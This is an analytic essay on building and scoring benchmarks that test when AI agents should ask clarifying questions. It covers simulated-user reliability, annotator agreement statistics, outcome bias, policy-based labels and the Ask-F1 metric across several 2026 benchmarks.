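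To reduce these errors, Trinh and colleagues reviewed every task on which the judge's recall was below 80% and added example questions until recall rose above 85%. At 85%, the same agent would get all four answers 52% of the time. A later model may word its questions in ways the examples don't cover, so recall needs checking again when new models take the test.

Some questions don't fit neatly into "relevant" or "irrelevant", and Trinh and colleagues have three rules for them:

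- A question that raises a general topic without isolating the gap is irrelevant.
- A question that partly overlaps with a blocker gets the stored answer if a helpful person would naturally give that answer in reply.
- A question that covers several blockers counts for only one, the one it targets most directly.

The first rule stops an agent from getting every answer by asking "What else do you need?" The third can penalise an agent for considerately combining two questions. Suppose a database task about schools has four blockers, including the missing definition of an "overcrowded" school and uncertainty about which of seven similar columns contains the overall rating. The agent asks, "How many pupils make a school overcrowded, and which column is the overall rating?" The judge matches this to the missing definition, and the tool returns only the number of pupils.

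The agent's one question was relevant, so its precision is 100%, but it addressed only one of the four blockers, so its recall is 25%. If it had asked the two halves as separate questions, its precision would still be 100% and its recall would be 50%. Trinh and colleagues use the rule to keep the blockers independent, which makes the scores easy to calculate. A person would have answered both halves, and would probably prefer one interruption to two. An agent that notices half the answer is missing can ask again. If it picks a column instead, it is labelled as never having asked about the rating.

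### A user who explains later

Raghavendra and colleagues designed SWE-INTERACT for a different purpose, to test how agents work with developers who reveal what they want only gradually. They adapted 75 programming tasks from three benchmarks and modelled the user on SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. They chose its most common type of user, the "Expert Nitpicker", who sends short, casual messages and corrects the work piece by piece. They combined this with the most common way of working, in which the agent writes almost all the code.

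The best agents solved about half of the tasks when they got the full instructions at the start, and about a quarter when they worked with this user. The user brings up most requirements without waiting for a question, so the drop doesn't measure poor judgment about when to ask. In an audit of 287 failed runs, the most common causes were bugs in the code and requirements the agent had received and then forgotten.

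This kind of user can make a good early question look useless. One example conversation in the simulator's instructions is about removing duplicate code. The agent asks whether to move the code into a shared helper or keep it local, and exactly which area to clean up. The user isn't sure and tells it to check the files and propose a quick plan. Once the agent has done the work, the user complains that the old code is still there and should have been deleted. Many developers behave like this, but to a builder comparing runs with and without the early question, it would seem to have no value because the user wasn't ready to answer.

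The simulated user also leaves out requirements, and these omissions made up about 12% of the causes assigned to failures. In one task, the agent had to write a function that checks whether a book cover's web address is on an approved list. The user described a function that takes both the address and the list, but the tests also called it with the address alone. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that such failures are probably the benchmark's fault.

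They also replaced their nitpicking persona with a neutral one that simply introduced the requirements when the agent asked. Conversations with the nitpicker were nearly twice as long for four of the five agents, and four of the five solved fewer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 29.3% with the neutral user to 22.7% with the nitpicker. The tasks and tests were the same, so a label based on success would depend partly on the simulated user's persona.

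### When the answer is wrong

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 tasks that involve finding information or taking actions on websites. For each task, a language model played four people who differed in age, income, education and other respects. It rewrote the request in each person's words and then answered the agent's questions. The agents also attempted every task with the original request.

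The model simulating the person was told to answer truthfully from the original task and, if the task didn't settle the matter, to answer as that person plausibly would. These instructions encourage it to invent details. It added details that were not in the task in 78% of its answers and contradicted the task in 9%.

In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated people said 2025 or 2026, but the website held data for 2024, and all four runs failed. When given the original request, the agent asked nothing and succeeded. The question was reasonable, and the answers were plausible for somebody living in 2026. They were wrong because the simulated people didn't know which year it was in their simulated world. Anyone comparing only the outcomes would conclude that the agent should not have asked.

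Li and colleagues also ran an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting. On 36 tasks that involve an action, such as making a booking, its success rate with the original requests fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. Five tasks went from success to failure and one from failure to success. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 25 points to no change. The five new failures happened because the simulated user added a condition that was not in the task, such as asking for a message before the agent hired anyone, and the agent followed it.

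The simulated user and the scoring program can also disagree about what counts as success. In a hiring task, a simulated older person wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. Two agents prepared the offer and stopped, as this user had asked, and both failed the automatic check because they had sent nothing. The simulated user gave one agent the top rating of 5 and the other a 2. Either rating was defensible, because the simulated user had asked the agents to stop but still had the original instruction to make the hire.

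The other benchmarks have simple protections against invented answers. Ambig-SWE's simulated user says when it doesn't have the information, and SWE-INTERACT's is instructed never to make up a value. A builder who wants a more lifelike user could also give it facts such as the date and what the website contains, and have it reply "whatever is available" when it has no preference.

### How simulated users differ from real people

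Two studies replaced simulated users with people on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The agent handles requests such as returning an order, and an automatic check compares the final state of the shop's database with the correct one.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 shopping tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of about three points, so chance could explain part of the nine-point difference. Still, a gap of that size between two agents would look like a meaningful difference in ability.

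They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. They divided the tasks into six levels according to how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer (0%, 20% and so on up to 100%), and picked three tasks from each level. To measure how well the simulation predicted the results with people, they calculated

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

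Here $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level.

For participants in the United States, the calibration error was 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with the simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed 60% of the time with the simulated customer. These errors largely cancel out in the average, which was 45.2% with people and 50% with the simulated customer. The 50% average resulted from how the researchers picked the tasks.

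Some of this error probably comes from bad luck in the runs used to group the tasks, as with LHAW's labels. An agent whose true success rate is 31% will fail five times in a row about 16% of the time. New simulated runs on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the gap this explains.

It can't explain the differences between groups, because every group faced the same tasks and the same simulated results. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error for people in India (18.9 points) matched the error for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English.

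An agent that misunderstands some people more often than others has more reason to check what those people meant, but a label made with a single simulated user can't reflect this difference.

In a broader comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in all 165 of τ-bench's shopping and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, with a highest success rate of 77.8%. It did worse with four models trained specially to imitate people or users than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

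The customers simulated by GPT-4o were easier to deal with than people. They tended to give their name, email address, order number and date at once, whereas a person might give only a first name and ask for help with a return. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were perfectly clear.

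The main problem for labels is how much information the simulated user volunteers. If it supplies every detail in its first message, the agent has nothing left to ask about, and the benchmark will underestimate how often agents need to ask. When the benchmark's builder writes the opening request, as in LHAW, the simulated user can still volunteer too much in its replies. For example, a user who is asked for the file name and also gives the fiscal year helps an agent that never noticed the year was missing. HiL-Bench prevents this by using stored answers, but they sound nothing like a person.

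Making the simulated user more realistic is hard. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a more lifelike persona for GPT-5-mini and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Different groups of people had a similarity score of 92.7 when compared with one another.

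Neither study tested whether simulated users lead to wrong labels about when to ask. The participants were also playing roles from written instructions, and Zhou and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to coding. The success rates are disputable too, because participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful. But the studies show that changing who answers can change the measured result by as much as changing the agent might, which is enough reason to test a simulated user before relying on its labels.

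### Making a simulated user good enough

Simulated users are still the only practical choice for much of this work. Li and colleagues estimate that the simulated people and automatic judges in their 3,330 runs cost about $202, or six cents per run. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations. At that pace, 3,330 conversations would take people about 500 hours, and a builder who changed the prompt would have to repeat them.

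If the model behind a simulated user is open and frozen, other researchers can also repeat the experiment years later. This isn't guaranteed with commercial models. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, but it was no longer available.

One way to check a simulated user before trusting it is to test for leaks. The builder sends it questions that show no understanding of the task, such as "What else should I know?", and counts how many hidden details it reveals. The builder should also ask about things that have no stored answer, to see whether it invents one. SWE-INTERACT's neutral user would have failed the first test, because in one published example it gave the full specification in its opening message.

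Another useful test is to force the agent to ask a question when the request is already complete. The answer should make no difference, so a gain suggests that the simulated user is giving extra help, and a loss suggests that it is adding false or unnecessary conditions. Li and colleagues in effect ran this test on GPT-6 Astra, and the 11-point drop led them to find the invented conditions.

Builders should also repeat the runs with a different model as the simulated user, as Raghavendra and colleagues did with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. With Opus 4.7 as the user, the GPT-5.5 agent scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8, 25.3% to 22.7%. With GPT-5.5 as the user, Opus 4.8 was ahead, 30.7% to 24.0%. The gaps are only two and five tasks out of 75, so the change of order may be chance, but neither set of runs is enough on its own to name a winner. For labels, the equivalent test is to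 count how many verdicts change when the simulated user changes. Agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because two language models can share tendencies.

The remaining check is to collect some answers from people. A builder could give people the same facts as the simulated user, ask them questions that agents have already asked, and compare the replies, noting whether each person supplied the missing detail, added something else, or did not understand the question. If a person's reply differs from the simulated user's, the builder can continue the run from that point with each reply and see whether the result changes. A 91% agreement rate would have a margin of error of about four percentage points with 200 questions and about eight with 50.

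Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar compromise for whole tasks. Researchers can compare agents broadly with simulated users, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks that covers every subject area, and report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

The sample has to include the kinds of people who will use the agent. If Seshadri and colleagues had recruited only speakers of Standard American English, they would have found an average success rate of 50.6% with people and 50% with the simulated customer, and the simulation would have looked almost perfectly accurate.

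## Having people judge whether the agent should have asked

A benchmark builder can't tell from outcomes whether a question was warranted, so they may show several people the agent's situation and ask what the agent should have done. The builder has to decide what these annotators see, which answers they may give, who they are, and how to combine their answers into one label.

### What annotators see and how they answer

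For DelegationBench, Pochampally wrote 156 short scenarios. Each contains a user's instruction, a few facts about the context, and one proposed tool call. In one scenario, the user writes "Move Project Sync to 3 PM to resolve the conflict", and the proposed call changes the start time of that event. Another scenario has the same calendar and proposed call, but the user writes "Review my calendar for conflicts tomorrow and tell me what you find."

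The benchmark has 48 such pairs. A quarter of them vary whether the user requested the action, as in the calendar example. The others vary how serious a mistake would be, whether the user can undo the action, or whether other people will see the result. The two scenarios in a pair should differ in only one feature, but Pochampally later found that 13 of the 24 pairs about seriousness or undoing also differ in something else. Of the remaining 60 scenarios, 24 test whether risky-sounding words matter more than real consequences, 16 reword other scenarios, 12 omit a fact that the action requires, and eight are borderline cases.

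Three computer science students with a background in AI independently labelled every scenario with one of four answers: act, ask for permission, request missing information, or refuse. None of them had helped build the benchmark. They worked from written definitions of the four answers and didn't see any model's answers or what Pochampally expected them to choose.

If at least two students agreed, their answer became the label. This produced 69 labels for "act", 71 for "ask", eight for "request" and one for "refuse". The students were unanimous on 79 scenarios and split two to one on 70. They gave three different answers on the other seven, which Pochampally left unlabeled.

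These scenarios don't include a run. To judge whether the agent should ask or keep looking at step two of the quarterly report, an annotator would also need to know that there is a shared drive and that the agent hasn't opened it yet.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate phones, showed two annotators the instruction, the interaction history, a screenshot, the safety protocol and the agent's output. They didn't see the model's name, the reference label, the automatic score or each other's judgments. They could flag a case as ambiguous for a third expert to settle.

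Those two annotators worked in product operations and knew mobile apps. For questions on technical forums, Rao and Daumé hired ten people who had administered Unix systems, because a layperson can't tell which missing detail matters. It is harder to say who is an expert on when an agent needs permission. Whether an assistant may move a meeting without checking depends on how much the calendar's owner would mind, and a computer science student has no special insight into that.

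### Correcting agreement for chance

If annotators often disagree, a label may depend mainly on who provided it. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two people give the same answer, but even people answering at random would sometimes agree. Chance-corrected statistics correct for this.

Take two of Pochampally's annotators, B and C, and count only whether they would let the agent act. B chose "act" 61 times and C 76 times, and they agreed on 115 of the 156 scenarios. These totals determine the rest of the table:

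| | C: act | C: don't act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: act | 48 | 13 | 61 |
| B: don't act | 28 | 67 | 95 |
| Total | 76 | 80 | 156 |

The observed agreement is $p_o = 115/156 = 0.737$. If B and C had kept their totals but spread their answers over the scenarios at random, they would both have chosen "act" in some cases and both have chosen "don't act" in others. The expected agreement is

$$p_e = \frac{61}{156}\cdot\frac{76}{156} + \frac{95}{156}\cdot\frac{80}{156} = 0.503$$

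Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.737 - 0.503}{1 - 0.503} = 0.471$$

So agreement of 74%, which may sound respectable, is slightly less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

The table also shows that B's greater overall caution explains only part of the disagreement between B and C. If B were more cautious but otherwise saw the scenarios the same way, they would have disagreed on 15 scenarios, with C choosing "act" in all of them. They disagreed on 41, and B chose "act" in 13 of those.

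Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of annotators. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance. Across the three pairs of annotators, 106 of 468 comparisons (22.65%) were disagreements about whether to act, while chance would give 49.58%:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} = 1 - \frac{0.2265}{0.4958} = 0.543$$

With all four answers, alpha drops to 0.437. Judging from the counts, all three annotators would have stopped the agent in 24 scenarios but disagreed about why. A label for "the agent shouldn't have gone ahead" is therefore more reliable than one for whether it should have asked for permission, requested a fact or refused.

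Chance-corrected measures of agreement, such as kappa, can mislead when nearly all cases fall into one category. In a separate check, two reviewers judged whether 200 of the agents' tool calls were correct. They agreed on 95.5% of the calls, but kappa was only 0.173. Both reviewers considered almost every call correct, so they would have agreed on about 94.6% by chance. Papers that report kappa should therefore also give the raw agreement and how often each annotator gave each answer.

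### How high an agent could meaningfully score

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored highest of the ten models Pochampally tested, agreeing with the majority label on 73.4% of scenarios. When Pochampally compared each annotator with the other two, agreement ranged from 73.8% to 79.8%. These figures are not enough to conclude that the model is nearly as good as a person and has almost no room to improve.

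Pochampally warns against treating these figures as a ceiling. They cover only the scenarios on which the other two annotators agreed, but the model's score also includes those on which those two disagreed and the annotator left out of the comparison cast the deciding vote. A consistent agent can also agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose each yes-or-no case has a best answer, and each annotator independently finds it 80% of the time. Two annotators will agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, but an agent that always finds the best answer will agree with each of them 80% of the time.

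In *IHBench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, a language model judge agreed with the human annotators slightly more than they agreed with one another. The paper's explanation is that the judge applied one standard throughout, while the human ratings came from about 30 people per study, each with their own standard.

To match all of DelegationBench's labels, an agent would have to predict how three particular students voted on contested cases. If two thirds of all potential annotators favour asking in some scenario, a panel of three will label it "ask" only 74% of the time, and an agent that asks would be marked wrong the other 26% of the time.

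The annotators split two to one on whether to act in 53 of the 156 scenarios. If the wider population were divided in the same proportion on those scenarios and unanimous on the rest, an agent that always sided with the wider majority would match a new panel's verdicts about 91% of the time. This rough estimate suggests that differences between agents scoring above 90% would mean little. Flash-Lite scores 75.7% on this simpler choice, so the models still have room to improve.

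Switching annotators usually changes the scores more than switching models does. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with annotator B on 52.7% of scenarios and with annotator C on 77.9%. The ranking of the models was much more stable, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 between different annotators' rankings. The labels can therefore support a claim that one model matches these annotators better than another, but not that a model is right 70% of the time.

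Even a good score doesn't prove good judgment. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for phrases about missing information and for risk words. It agreed with the labels 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision differed within only nine of the 48 pairs, so it mostly didn't respond to the features the pairs were designed to test.

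### Easy cases and open choices

*A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) reports much higher agreement. Its dataset, ClariEdge, tests whether a system recognises that a user's last message is ambiguous. Two of the researchers labelled 80 examples as clear or ambiguous and disagreed on only four, giving a kappa of 0.875.

The sample consisted of 40 randomly chosen clear messages, 20 ambiguous ones, and 20 "hard" clear ones that look ambiguous until one reads the conversation. In one hard example, a user who has already mentioned working in the Northeast division asks when the services of "this division" are available. All four disagreements were among the hard clear messages, which left the annotators agreeing on 80% of them. That is about what chance would give, since both annotators called nearly all of the hard messages clear.

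The high kappa therefore comes largely from cases that few people would argue about. The annotators had also helped define what counted as ambiguous, while Pochampally's students had to apply someone else's definitions. So a kappa of 0.875 on one dataset and 0.471 on another doesn't show that the first team was more careful. Builders could make such figures comparable by reporting agreement separately for easy and hard cases.

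Agreement also depends on how narrow a judgment annotators have to make. Rao and Daumé gave pairs of experts 500 forum posts with ten possible questions for each. The experts had to pick the best question and mark any others that were acceptable. Kappa was only 0.15 for the best question but 0.58 for whether a question was acceptable. When the researchers checked whether one expert's best question was acceptable to the other, kappa rose to 0.87.

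On about 85% of the posts, both experts accepted at least three of the same questions. A benchmark that credits only one of these questions would penalise an agent for asking another good one, so it should credit any question that the annotators consider reasonable.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators may disagree about how bad an interruption is. In the quarterly report example, going ahead without asking has an expected loss of 20. An annotator who counts a question as a loss of 10 will want the agent to ask, and one who counts it as a loss of 25 will want it to go ahead, even though they agree on all the facts. The definitions in DelegationBench don't specify the loss from an interruption, so each annotator has to supply a figure. A benchmark builder could state the figure, or have annotators estimate the chance of a mistake and the loss from asking separately.

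Annotators may also disagree about the agent's authority. In the 12 pairs that vary whether the user requested the action, 80.6% of votes were for "act" when the user had requested it and 52.8% when the user had asked for something narrower. One annotator chose "act" one fewer time when the request was narrower, and another chose it seven fewer times. Some people evidently think that an assistant that finds a calendar conflict may fix it, while others want it only to report the conflict. Reading the scenario more closely won't settle this, because they disagree about how much the instruction implies.

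Disagreement can also come from unclear instructions. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, two annotators agreed in all 60 conversations about whether the chatbot had asked a particular question about red eyes. On another set of 60 cases, they disagreed about five, mostly because they differed on how strictly to apply the criteria for escalation, and settled these by discussion. If the dispute is only about what the instructions mean, a builder can rewrite them and have the annotators repeat the work.

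Finally, annotators make mistakes. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared one person's verdicts on whether to intervene in 60 agent runs with those of an automatic overseer. Three times, the annotator meant to press "y" for yes but pressed "n". Correcting these slips raised kappa from 0.791 to 0.900. The paper reports both values, which is good practice because people usually look for slips where two verdicts differ, so a slip that happens to produce agreement will probably go unnoticed.

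DelegationBench seems to contain some mistakes or misunderstandings too. In the 12 scenarios that omit a necessary fact, Pochampally intended the correct answer to be "request". In one of them, the user wants the final report in the archive, but there are two files called final_report.pdf. All ten models requested the missing fact every time, but most annotators chose "act" in three of the 12. An agent would lose points for asking a sensible question in those three scenarios.

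### What to do with contested cases

A majority vote gives most cases a definite label, but the label doesn't show how close the vote was. Of DelegationBench's 69 "act" labels, 25 had one dissenting annotator. The benchmark penalizes an agent for asking in those cases as much as in cases where all three annotators thought it should act.

Weighting the votes by confidence wouldn't solve this problem. Annotator C gave the highest confidence rating to 155 of 156 answers, while B's average was 3.3 out of 5. A weighted vote would mostly favour whoever uses the top of the scale.

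Majority judgments are more stable with more annotators. In *ECLAIR*, Murzaku, Liu and colleagues (2025) had annotators label 100 difficult queries that real users had put to Adobe's AI assistant. The annotators saw each query, a version that software had rewritten using the conversation, and the chat history. They wrote the question the assistant should ask or entered "None needed".

Each query first went to three of four annotators. If they disagreed about whether a question was necessary, the fourth also labelled it, and a fifth person broke any two-two tie. This gives the same result as a majority vote of five people on every query, but saves work on the easy ones.

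The improvement is modest when opinion really is divided. If two thirds of potential annotators favour asking, this procedure returns "ask" 79% of the time, compared with 74% for a simple panel of three. Reaching 95% would take a panel of 23.

Adjudication means settling annotators' disagreements through an expert's decision or a discussion. It works well for slips and unclear instructions, since someone can check what the annotator meant or what the rule requires. It works less well when annotators differ about how much of a burden an interruption is or how much authority the agent has, because the label then reflects the preferences of the adjudicator or of whoever argued more persuasively. Builders should measure agreement before adjudication, as *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* did, because the final labels don't show where annotators disagreed.

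Soft labels keep the division of opinion. If two annotators choose "ask" and one chooses "act", the label is two thirds "ask" and one third "act". Pochampally compared these shares with how often each model gave each answer in five attempts, using the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences. A model that always asks in this case has a score of

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + \left(0 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \approx 0.22$$

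A model that always acts does worse, scoring 0.89 (lower is better). Scoring against soft labels treats a close call more fairly than a majority label does. But the best possible score, 0, goes to a model that asks two thirds of the time and acts one third of the time, and users don't want an assistant that decides at random whether to check. Qwen 3.6 27B, the least consistent of the ten models, came seventh in agreement with the majority labels but third on the Brier score, possibly in part because the Brier score rewards this randomness. Soft labels are better suited to judging an agent that reports how likely people are to want a question.

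Builders can also drop contested cases. Keeping only unanimous scenarios would shrink DelegationBench by about half and raise GPT-5.6 Sol's agreement from 58.1% to 72.7%, though the ranking of the ten models would stay almost the same. Dropping cases is therefore fairly safe for comparing models, but it removes the situations where users are most likely to disagree with what an agent does. Publishing each annotator's answers, as Pochampally did, lets others apply a different rule.

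### Hiding what happened next

Annotators who read a complete run also know how it ended, so they are prone to outcome bias. In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died.

Another of their examples is closer to the decision whether to ask. A physician chooses between two diagnostic tests that are equally good overall. When the test pointed to one of the two diseases, participants rated the choice of test −0.07 if the operation that followed succeeded and −1.30 if it failed. Baron and Hershey suggest that a bad outcome makes some arguments more noticeable, including the argument that the decision maker could have gathered more information. When an agent's run fails, this would bias annotators towards saying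 that the agent should have asked.

Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. They made a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

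Telling annotators to ignore the outcome is probably not enough to prevent outcome bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, the larger repetition of Baron and Hershey's experiment, also found the bias among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Baron and Hershey point out that if we don't know what a decision maker knew, a bad outcome may be evidence that the risk was foreseeable. This argument is weaker for agents because an annotator can read what the agent had seen. If annotators need to know how common a mistake is, a benchmark builder can give them the rate across many similar tasks instead of the result of this one, provided the agent could have known that rate too.

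The remedy is to end the log at the moment of decision. If the agent asked a question, the log should end before the answer. If it never asked, the builder has to choose where to end it. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark of workplace decisions, ends the log immediately before an action that would change something outside the agent. This works for sending an email or deleting a file, but for the quarterly report the log should end earlier, when the agent picks calendar quarters and starts to build the table.

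Shortening the log doesn't help if annotators can still infer how the run ended. If the builder selects only failed runs, annotators will soon notice, so the sample should include successful ones. File names can also reveal the answer. In one study in *Human Interventions as Labels*, the annotator could see episode names whose endings encoded the correct answer. The annotator reported not noticing, and the researchers used meaningless names in later studies.

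However, people can still disagree when bias is removed. In *Variation in Expert Opinion in Medical Malpractice Review*, pairs of anesthesiologists judged 103 malpractice claims, with likely sources of bias removed or held constant, and agreed on only 62% of them. The reviewers relied on their own unstated standards, which the paper contrasts with assessment against criteria written in advance.

### Using a written policy instead of opinion

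A builder can do the same for agents by deriving labels from a written policy. In another part of the DelegationBench paper, Pochampally did this for 96 cases. One policy allows an agent to reschedule a meeting if every attendee is an employee, unless the meeting is in a protected time slot. There are four combinations of these two facts, and a program can work out the label for each:

| Every attendee is an employee | Protected time slot | Label |
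|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Act |
| Yes | Yes | Ask |
| No | No | Ask |
| No | Yes | Ask |

These labels require no annotators, and nobody who accepts the policy and the facts can dispute them. The three models that Pochampally tested also did much better on these cases than on the students' labels. The average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and their accuracy on cases where they should ask was between 97.3% and 100%. This suggests that their lower agreement with the students doesn't come from a general inability to follow rules.

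The difficulty is then in interpreting the policy's wording. If a company requires its agent to confirm the reporting period whenever a request doesn't state it, a request for the quarterly report is labeled "ask", whichever quarters the user meant. But if the user writes "the Q3 report, same as last year", people can disagree about whether the request states the period. They may also agree that the policy requires a question but think it is too strict. The label shows what the company decided, which may not be what a sensible user would want.

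A policy may also omit things a careful person would consider. In Pochampally's test, all six wrong decisions under the ordinary-language policies were unnecessary questions. The models asked because the case mentioned a legal hold or a review, although the policy didn't make either a condition. But many employees would also check before touching a file under a legal hold.

An agent may also have permission to act but lack the information it needs. In a related experiment with 48 cases, five models made the right choice 99.7% of the time when the policy required them to ask, but only 73.5% of the time when it allowed them to act. Pochampally traced much of this gap to three sets of tasks in which the agent was allowed to send or post a message but had not been told what to say. These tasks were labeled "act" based on the policy, even though it was sensible to ask for the text.

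## Scoring an agent's questions against the labels

A label usually applies to a task, a gap in a task or a moment in a run, while an agent asks specific questions in its own words. To score the agent, a benchmark builder has to match its questions to the labels, then decide how heavily to penalize an unnecessary question compared with a gap the agent never asked about.

### How Ask-F1 works

HiL-Bench scores questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Its ask tool first checks whether each question targets one of the task's blockers. Let $Q$ be the questions the agent asked and $Q_{\text{rel}}$ those that matched a blocker. Let $B$ be the task's blockers and $B_{\text{addr}}$ those that at least one question addressed. Trinh and colleagues then calculate

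$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|Q_{\text{rel}}|}{|Q|}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|B_{\text{addr}}|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything. In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five blockers, and its questions address four of them. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that asked only one question about the same task would score 33% if that question addressed a blocker.

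Suppose the quarterly report has four blockers: which quarters the company uses, which currency to report in, what to name the file, and whether to include a subsidiary the company has sold. The agent asks six questions. Three match the quarters, the currency and the file name. A fourth asks whether to use the preliminary or the audited sales figures. This is a sensible question because the shared drive contains both, but the builder didn't register it as a blocker. The last two ask for details that the request already gives. The agent never asks about the subsidiary.

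Its precision is 3/6 = 0.5 and its recall is 3/4 = 0.75, so

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 + 0.75} = 0.60$$

### Sensible questions that match no blocker

In that score, the question about the sales figures counts against the agent exactly as much as the two pointless ones. A list of known gaps can confirm that a question was called for, but Ask-F1 also treats every question that isn't on the list as unwarranted. The builder could handle the question about the sales figures differently:

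| Treatment of the unregistered question | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as irrelevant | 3/6 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| Leave it out of the calculation | 3/5 | 3/4 | 0.67 |
| Credit it in precision | 4/6 | 3/4 | 0.71 |
| Credit it and add a fifth gap to the list | 4/6 | 4/5 | 0.73 |

The last treatment also lowers the recall of every agent that didn't ask about the sales figures.

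Trinh and colleagues have a partial defence in their sufficiency test, which shows that a model can pass with the registered answers alone. No other answer can therefore be essential, but an unregistered question may still be warranted. For example, an agent that finds two sets of sales figures can't know which one the tests require.

HiL-Bench excludes gaps with easily guessed answers, so an agent also loses precision if it asks the user to confirm a common default before changing something important, even if a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

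Researchers in other fields have the same problem with incomplete lists. *QO-Bench* (2026) tests systems that retrieve lists of events, and one system's database held about 5.6 times as many events as the benchmark's pool. The paper calls a retrieved item outside the pool "unjudged, not wrong" and presents its precision figures as lower bounds. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) plants defects in software and asks agents to find them. It calculates precision from the reports that match a planted defect and separately checks whether the other reports are valid. Its main measure is recall, because a list of planted defects is better evidence of what an agent missed than of what it made up.

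A builder could treat questions the same way. Until someone reads the three unmatched questions in the example, precision could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, and Ask-F1 anywhere from 0.60 to 0.86. If that reader accepts only the question about sales figures, Ask-F1 is 0.71. But the reader must judge whether each question was warranted, so annotators may disagree here too.

### HiL-Bench's results

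Trinh and colleagues first reported detailed results for four models from early 2026. The pass rates below are pass@3:

| Tasks | Model | Pass rate, full information | Pass rate, ask tool | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
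| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Programming | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Programming | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Programming | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

(The paper's running text differs slightly from its table. It gives the best pass rates with the ask tool as 38% and 12%, instead of 39.3% and 9.4%.)

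The models fell short in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per database task, although these tasks have about four blockers each and a question can count toward only one of them. More than half of its questions were relevant, so its low score comes from asking too few questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6 questions per database task and found most of the blockers, but only about a third of its questions were relevant.

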